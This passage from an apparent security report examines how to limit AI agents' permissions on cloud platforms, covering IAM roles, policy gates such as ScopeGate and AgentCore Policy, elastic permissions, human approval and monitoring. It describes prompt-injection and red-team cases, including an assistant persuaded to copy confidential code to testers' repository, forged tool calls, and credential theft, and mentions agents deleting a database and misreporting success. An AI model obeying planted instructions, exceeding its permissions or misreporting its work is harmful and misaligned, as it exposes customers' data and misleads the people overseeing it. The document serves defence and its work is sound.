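- Reveal anything in the knowledge base, including a confidential page that someone indexed by mistake.
- Promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer.
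- Write text to the log, where the operations agent may read it.
- Repeat searches and model calls at the shop's expense.

Most of these harms are small and fall on the shop, and the attacker gains little from the first. An instruction planted in the knowledge base would be worse, because it would reach other customers' conversations. The assistant could tell those customers to send their card details to a false address. No role can prevent this, because the assistant must be allowed to write to customers to do its job.

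The list would also be longer for an attacker who ran code inside the attachment function. The function's role covers the whole attachments bucket, and only the function's code narrows the credentials to one folder. Malicious code would skip that step and read every customer's photographs. The attacker still couldn't reach the invoices or backups.

### When an approved destination carries the data out

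An agent can leak data through a site its company has approved. Help Net Security describes a Mandiant test of a company's internal AI assistant, which managed code repositories and the systems that build and release software. The testers persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise and gave it access to their own repository on an outside code-hosting site. Because the company had approved that site, the assistant copied confidential code there without being blocked.

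A list of permitted domains could not distinguish the company's account on the site from the testers'. Narrower write credentials would not have helped either, because the testers supplied the credential for their own repository. The company could have reduced the loss by limiting how many repositories the assistant could read for one task, or it could have used a filter that recognises accounts as well as domains. It could not have blocked the site if the assistant's job was to manage code there.

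The same difficulty arises with any service the company uses where strangers can also hold accounts, including email and shared documents. Network limits block many destinations with little effort, but for those still allowed, another control has to check what the agent is sending and to whom.

### Do narrow roles make agents useless?

Companies use agents so that nobody has to list every step in advance. A narrow role barely interferes with this for the support assistant, which can answer questions in any order and wording with two storage actions. The role limits what the assistant can access but leaves it free to choose its steps. An operations agent is harder to restrict because nobody knows which service will fail next. The shop could let it read widely, except for secrets and customers' data, and let it change a service only while repairing it. Someone would then have to approve that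 permission, even at three in the morning, or write rules that grant it automatically.

Narrow policies also break programs when they leave out a permission the code needs, as one of PrivLess's reduced policies did. AWS recommends IAM Access Analyzer, which drafts a policy from the role's activity recorded in CloudTrail. The draft can omit permissions for a task that runs once a year, or for actions that CloudTrail doesn't record by default. For an agent, the draft can also allow too much, because the log includes the agent's mistakes. A person has to review the draft, and AWS suggests repeating the review every quarter.

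Broad ready-made policies also need monitoring, because the provider can change them. According to Yeboah-Duako and Datta, in December 2021 AWS accidentally added permission to read stored files to a support service policy that was meant to allow access only to information about those files. Custom policies avoid unexpected changes by the provider, but they grow long. AWS splits its sample deployment policies into three parts because a managed policy can't exceed 6,144 characters.

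Many companies seem to be putting off defining what their agents may do. In an October 2026 survey by Illumio, a security company, 1,100 IT and security decision-makers chose their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter picked explicitly defining what an agent may do, which ranked last, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. Guardrails built into the AI, outside containment and human oversight ranked near the top. Yet most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat.

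The result may understate how many organisations use this control, because respondents could name only two controls and containment from outside overlaps with it. But use was also low in another survey. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 33% of organisations gave their agents least-privilege access. Cequence Security and Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at large organisations that were using or evaluating agents. Both surveys come from firms that sell security products or services, and both rely on what people say about their own companies.

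Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara thinks companies put off narrow limits because it is hard to say what a new agent should be allowed to do and nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. They plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes." AWS similarly supplies broad roles for development and tells customers to narrow them before production. Nandakumara advises companies to start with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would hurt them most, list the three or four things it needs to do, and limit it to those. This would take the shop an afternoon.

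### Separate identities for agents

Giving each agent its own role becomes hard to manage when agents start other agents for short jobs. At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*. Companies can use it to tell apart agents that share a role, refer to each one in access policies and see in CloudTrail which one acted, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. The feature is in preview and covers AgentCore and Amazon's Kubernetes service.

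AWS compares the environment in which a program runs with a template before issuing temporary credentials, rather than relying on the program's own statement of what it is. According to 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, the tokens last at most one hour and the certificates last 12 hours by default, which administrators can shorten to one hour.

With such identities, an account could let each agent read only its own memories even if all its agents shared a role, but somebody still has to write that policy. If the shop gave its assistant a verified identity but left the storage wildcard in place, the theft would still succeed, though CloudTrail would record more precisely who took the invoices. Verifying a misled agent's identity also doesn't reveal the attack, because the identity is genuine.

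AWS's other preview, IAM Credential Broker, covers services outside AWS. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* explains that the broker keeps the underlying credentials and gives programs short-lived tokens for services such as Salesforce, Azure and Google Cloud. An agent acting for a user gets only that user's rights. With the broker, an agent like PocketOS's would have no permanent token to find in a file. But the user approves access only once, and the broker renews the tokens in the background until the task is done, so the agent can keep access long after any one token expires. AgentCore has a similar store, which AWS calls a token vault.

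None of this distinguishes a developer from a coding assistant running on the developer's laptop with the same login. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows one way to tell them apart. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex leave identifying details in the settings of the programs they start. A company's login system can add these details to the token it issues, and another new AWS feature carries them into CloudTrail. An investigator could then see which agent session deleted a bucket. AWS presents the feature as a way to authorise requests as well as record them, so a company might also let engineers delete databases but forbid their agents to do so. Steele assumes that agents don't hide what they are, which is fair for accidents like Grigorev's, but malicious code could remove the details and pass for the engineer.

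Google lets customers give each Vertex AI agent a custom service account or a separate agent identity, though the broad shared service agent remains the default. A company that uses Microsoft's Entra ID can connect it to AWS's broker, which applies the company's existing access rules. On Azure, the long-lived keys that come with Microsoft's AI resources are the more urgent problem, because anyone who obtains one can use it without an agent's identity.

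## How well do checks on an agent's actions work while it runs?

IAM checks whether a role may make a request but not whether the request makes sense, so companies can add other runtime checks. A check's placement largely determines what it can catch.

| Where the check sits | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| On the incoming text | Text that looks like an order | A plausible lie in an ordinary tone |
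| In the model's instructions | Actions the model agrees not to take | Text that persuades the model otherwise |
| On the proposed action | Any call outside the rules, whatever led to it | A harmful call within the rules, or an action that takes another route |
| With a human approver | An action that looks wrong to a person | An action that looks routine |
| In monitoring afterwards | Further harm | The first harmful action |

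In LogJack, filters missed almost all the planted commands, and agents told only to report sometimes still tried to run one. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who write that "the model is never the control". Their most important recommendation is to refuse every tool call that no rule allows.

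### How ScopeGate decides

A policy gate is an ordinary program between the model and its tools. The model proposes a call, and the gate allows or refuses it. ScopeGate, which Mellafe Zuvic published in June 2026, receives the tool's name, the values the model filled in and some trusted context from the application. It then checks the call in a fixed order:

1. **Scope:** The policy must list the tool. An unknown or misspelled name fails.
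2. **Authorization:** Each restricted value, such as the account that receives a payment, must be on a list of approved values.
3. **Money ceiling:** The amount must be a finite number between zero and a limit.
4. **Idempotency:** An action that must not happen twice needs a key from the application, which is a unique label for that operation.
5. **Default deny:** The gate allows only calls that pass every check, and treats an error in its own code as a refusal.

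In symbols, ScopeGate allows a call to tool t if

t ∈ T, and v_k ∈ A_k for every restricted value v_k, and 0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling, and the key is present

T is the set of listed tools and A_k is the set of approved values for item k. The last two conditions apply only to tools that need them. A call has to meet every condition, so the order of the conditions affects which reason the gate reports for a refusal but not the decision. The published algorithm checks only that a key exists, so the payment service still has to detect reused keys.

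### Why the policy must not come from the model

Injected text can change the account number in a proposed payment. If the model also wrote the list of approved accounts, the same text could add the attacker's account to it, and the gate would approve the payment. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires people to write the policy, store it where the model can't change it and leave it unchanged during a conversation. The policy can't include model output from any stage, including a draft written before the agent goes into service.

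AWS lets a model draft the rules for its own gate. An administrator describes the rules in ordinary language, and the model translates them into Cedar, AWS's policy language. Software then checks that the rules refer to real tools, and a mathematical analysis looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or conflict. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a similar method, a loop in which one component drafts Cedar rules and others criticise them.

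Having a model draft the rules is less dangerous than letting the agent set its own limits, because the drafting model works from the administrator's description rather than a customer's ticket. But the analysis can't detect a consistent rule that differs from what the administrator wanted, such as a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500.

The risk is greater if the material used to draft rules includes text from outsiders. AWS Greenlight, which AWS released in preview in December 2026, can draft rules from sources that include tool-call logs, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). It can also propose changes based on an agent's recent activity. In the shop, a customer's ticket influences that activity. People review the proposals, and Greenlight shows them which recorded calls a new rule would block, so an attacker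 would also have to get a bad rule past the reviewer.

### What the ScopeGate tests cover

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 fixed ways of getting past the gate, including look-alike letters, invisible characters, misspelled tool names, strange amounts and missing keys. None of them worked. The same tests had found a hole in an earlier version, which refused an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling. NaN ("not a number") is never greater than anything, so that version let it through. The result of 0 out of 48 therefore describes the gate after its author had repaired it against these tests.

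In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 attacked the gate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. The gate refused all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. Nine other rounds produced malformed calls, and two produced harmless calls that the gate allowed. The gate refused none of the ten legitimate calls made by two other models.

Ten calls are too few to show that wrong refusals are rare. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow ten in a row about 6% of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056).

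The gate gives the same answer to the same call every time, so the attack results aren't failure rates either. The gate's security depends on whether anyone can find a call that it wrongly allows, and one model with 40 rounds is a modest search. The tests also centre on payments in simulated systems, and the same person wrote the gate and designed the attacks. Mellafe Zuvic describes the result as containment within this set of attacks and this budget.

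### The gate in front of the shop's assistant

The method should also work for storage. Suppose the shop had kept its original attachment function and put a gate in front of it. The gate's policy lists the function and the manual search, and allows "save" and "fetch" only in the attachments bucket. When a conversation starts, the web form's program sets the current ticket's folder as the only permitted one.

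| What a misled model tries | Deciding check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a file from the invoices bucket | Authorization | Refused |
| Delete the database backups | Authorization | Refused |
| Fetch a photograph from another customer's ticket | Authorization | Refused |
| Call a tool that changes IAM roles | Scope | Refused |
| Fetch the photograph from this ticket | All | Allowed |
| Promise a refund in the reply | None, because a reply is not a tool call | Not checked |

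A role limited to the attachments bucket would allow the request for another customer's photograph. The gate refuses it, but only because the permitted folder doesn't come from the customer's text.

### The gate that AWS offers

AWS's gate, Policy in AgentCore, has been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It works inside AgentCore's gateway, which passes calls from agents to tools. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gate blocks any call that no policy allows and hides tools that the agent could never use. A rule can combine facts from the user's signed token, which the model can't alter, with values that the model filled in. In one example, only Platinum customers get a bulk discount, and only on orders of 50 items or more.

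Cedar has no features that depend on earlier requests. This makes its decisions predictable, but like IAM, it can't count calls, so it would not have stopped the accounting agent's loop. AWS has since added separate limits to the gateway on requests, tokens and how long a connection stays open, according to *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, HKU SPACE's copy of an AWS announcement.

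The gate checks only calls that go through the gateway. If an agent can also run commands under its own role, those commands bypass the gate unless the company blocks them with IAM or routes them through the gateway too.

### What outsiders found in AWS's controls

AWS gives no error rates for its gate. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer (*Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want*, 2026) that customers need their own ways to test controls when one provider supplies both the agents' infrastructure and its security. Two outside tests of related AWS controls support this advice.

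AWS's business assistant, Amazon Quick, lets administrators switch off its chat agents. Jason Kao of Fog Security switched them off for a whole account, signed in as an ordinary user and sent a question directly to the service behind the interface, and an agent answered it. Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026) reports that AWS had enforced the restriction only in the interface. AWS fixed this within about a week of Kao's report but rated its severity as "none" and did not tell customers. Administrators could not have used IAM policies to block such requests, because those policies don't govern this feature.

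In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi showed that a logged-in attacker could run tools without the model by sending AgentCore's harness a message that looked like the model's own tool request. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) reports related flaws in Google's and Vercel's products. Instructions and model-level filters had no effect in some of these attacks because the model never ran. AWS fixed its managed service on 31 July, but a similar flaw remained in the open-source Strands code in early August.

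A gate between the harness and the tool could still refuse a forged call, so even a company whose model resists injected text well has a practical reason to check the action itself.

### A larger test of a similar gate

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a Cedar-based gate that also filters what tools return. If the shop's assistant asked for a customer record, such a gate could remove the card number before the model saw it. The team works at Redpanda, a software company that uses a version of the gate in production. They tested four models on 71 tasks in simulated copies of the business systems Jira and ServiceNow. In 20 of the tasks, an attacker adjusted to the agent's replies.

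A trial failed if protected data entered the model's prompt, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or the agent completed a forbidden action. With data-handling rules only in the prompt, 57.6% of trials failed, compared with 0.2% when the researchers added the gate. The full study had 3,621 trials, some with other set-ups.

Part of this difference comes from the definition of failure. A tool returning a protected value counts as a failure by itself, and a rule in the prompt can't prevent that. So the figures don't mean that more than half of the agents gave secrets away.

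The gate also lowered the share of trials in which the agents did what the user asked, from 79.1% to 60.9%. But some of the lost successes had broken the rules, and the share of trials in which the agents completed the task safely rose by about 22 percentage points.

Four answers contained an exact protected value that the gate had kept out of the prompt but the model had inferred from other information. In another trial, the agent learned something from the number of records left after filtering. The test did not cover human approval or rules that add up several actions.

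A gate can filter results only if it has a description of what the fields mean. Millstone and colleagues cite a count of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers, of which only 234 (13%) declared the structure of their results. For the rest, someone would have to write the description and keep it up to date.

### Permissions that change with the task

Fixed rules suit the support assistant better than an operations agent. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that policy engines assume the person writing the policy knows every action and resource in advance, which may not be the case when an agent chooses its own steps.

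In October 2026, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposed letting an agent's permissions grow and shrink. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can request more within limits set by its owner. Extra permissions expire after a set time, such as 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. No session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things. Permissions the agent has given up still count toward this rule, because what it has read may still be in its prompt.

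Each extra permission uses up a budget at the rate

cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w), with s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The sum covers all the extra permissions the agent holds. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The value of h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the session already has.

Suppose a coding agent has read public comments, which are untrusted input, so φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. Permission to read code then uses 1.5 units of budget a minute. Adding permission to write to a public code repository raises φ to 2/3 and s to 3, so the two permissions together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The system refuses any request that would complete the combination, however much budget is left.

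In a simulated attack, a planted comment contains instructions for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before the budget runs out, and the ceiling blocks both attempts to publish. The owner sees one request for 22 more repositories instead of 22 separate prompts, which makes the attack easier to notice.

The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate the idea, so the results aren't evidence of how real agents would behave. Nobody knows whether models would choose cheaper permissions if they saw the prices, but the limits hold either way. The ceiling also depends on correct labels. In the shop, every ticket is untrusted and every reply goes to an outsider, so the assistant could never read anything labelled sensitive. This would protect the invoices, but the shop would need an exception for customers' photographs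 if it labelled them sensitive too.

The budget limits how much extra access an agent holds but not how much harm it does. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so the proposal recommends forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

### A harness for cloud engineering

Sakhinana and Runkana, of Tata's research centre in India, tested a more complete set of controls on cloud tasks. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites this work as a "zero-trust harness", meaning that the software around the model checks every request the model makes. The harness gives each agent its own identity, sends its requests to a policy engine outside the model, runs deployments in isolation and restricts network traffic.

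Before a deployment moves to its next stage, the harness also checks the actual state of the system instead of relying on the model's report that everything worked. The agent can try to recover from failures up to 20 times, within limits that include 120 minutes and 500 tool calls.

*Agentic Cloud Engineering* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a test of 140 tasks, each run under six failure conditions, for a total of 840 runs. The harness refused every unauthorized request and allowed 139 of the 140 authorized ones. It wrongly refused the other one because an IAM role binding was misconfigured.

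Every run ended within its limits with all four models, although the share of tasks completed ranged from 56.4% for the weakest model to 95.0% for the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers accepted the models' own reports of success, four runs continued that should have stopped. These results come from controlled failures, so they are weak evidence of how well the limits would hold against an attacker who learns from each refusal.

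### What human approval adds

A person can catch a harmful action that nobody wrote a rule against, such as the DataTalks.Club deletion. The AWS and SANS specialists recommend having a person review every high-impact action, regardless of the system's confidence, and letting low-impact actions run without review.

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure that *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites. This is the best-known figure on careless approval, but it doesn't show whether users were careless. Most requests from a coding agent are probably harmless, so a careful person might approve just as many. To measure carelessness, researchers would have to mix harmful requests into ordinary work and count how many of them people approve. The paper lists such a study as future work. AWS's warnings about approval fatigue are plausible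 but include no measurements.

Approval also depends on what the person sees. An attacker who has misled the agent can influence any explanation the agent writes, as in Pasquini and colleagues' tests. Under the proposal, the explanation would instead come from facts that the system itself records, such as the task and the permissions the agent has requested.

The system must then carry out exactly what the person approved, and only once. Shah and Kathrotia describe research in which an agent that retried a step or restarted after a crash could use one approval several times, because it received a new single-use token each time. Counting each approval's uses in a data store outside the agent prevented this. Without that count, the shop could have paid a refund three times after an employee approved it once.

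### What monitoring finds

Monitoring limits harm that the other checks miss, but it depends on complete records. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that applied general rules to recorded agent runs. The rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, partly because the records lacked approvals and times. If the shop handled 1,000 harmless tickets a day, it would get 293 false alarms a day at that rate.

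Shah and Kathrotia tested fuller records on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a fault. These records track text as it moves between documents, the prompt and memory, and store approvals separately.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Standard traces of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Fuller records | 98.3% | 0% |

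The researchers designed both the faults and the records, which gave the fuller records an advantage. Still, the low figure for tool calls matters for the shop, because a call to fetch a file looks much the same whether a customer or an attacker's text prompted it. The fuller records add only about 500 bytes and usually less than a tenth of a millisecond per step, although some checks also need a call to a model.

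Even an accurate alarm may come too late, because agents act in milliseconds, while the AWS and SANS specialists measure in minutes how long a weakness stays open. They also advise collecting at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before adjusting the alarms, and the riskiest agents will be running during that month. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends flagging tool results that contain instructions or unexpected fields, a check that can work sooner.

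### When the role stays too broad

All these checks are weaker if an attacker can get the role's credentials. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* describes an attack by Zenity Labs in which one prompt made an AgentCore agent request its own credentials from the metadata service. The credentials gave the attacker every permission in the toolkit's broad default role. A gate could have refused the request for credentials, but once the attacker had them, later requests needed no tool calls that a gate or a human approver could examine. AWS dealt with the excessive permissions in September 2026, according to SC Media.

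A call that passes a check can also do something unintended when the tool runs it. AWS's software kit for AgentCore had a function that installed packages in a code interpreter. BeyondTrust found that a specially written package name could run commands there, and that AWS's first fix could be bypassed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that the interpreter's isolation held, but the commands could read the credentials of any role attached to the interpreter. A check that allowed package installation without inspecting the package name would have approved the call.

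In both cases, the role determines how much damage is possible. If the shop put a gate in front of its assistant but left the attachment function's wildcard storage permission in place, a contractor who replaced the function's code could still open all four buckets, and the gate would receive only ordinary requests for photographs.
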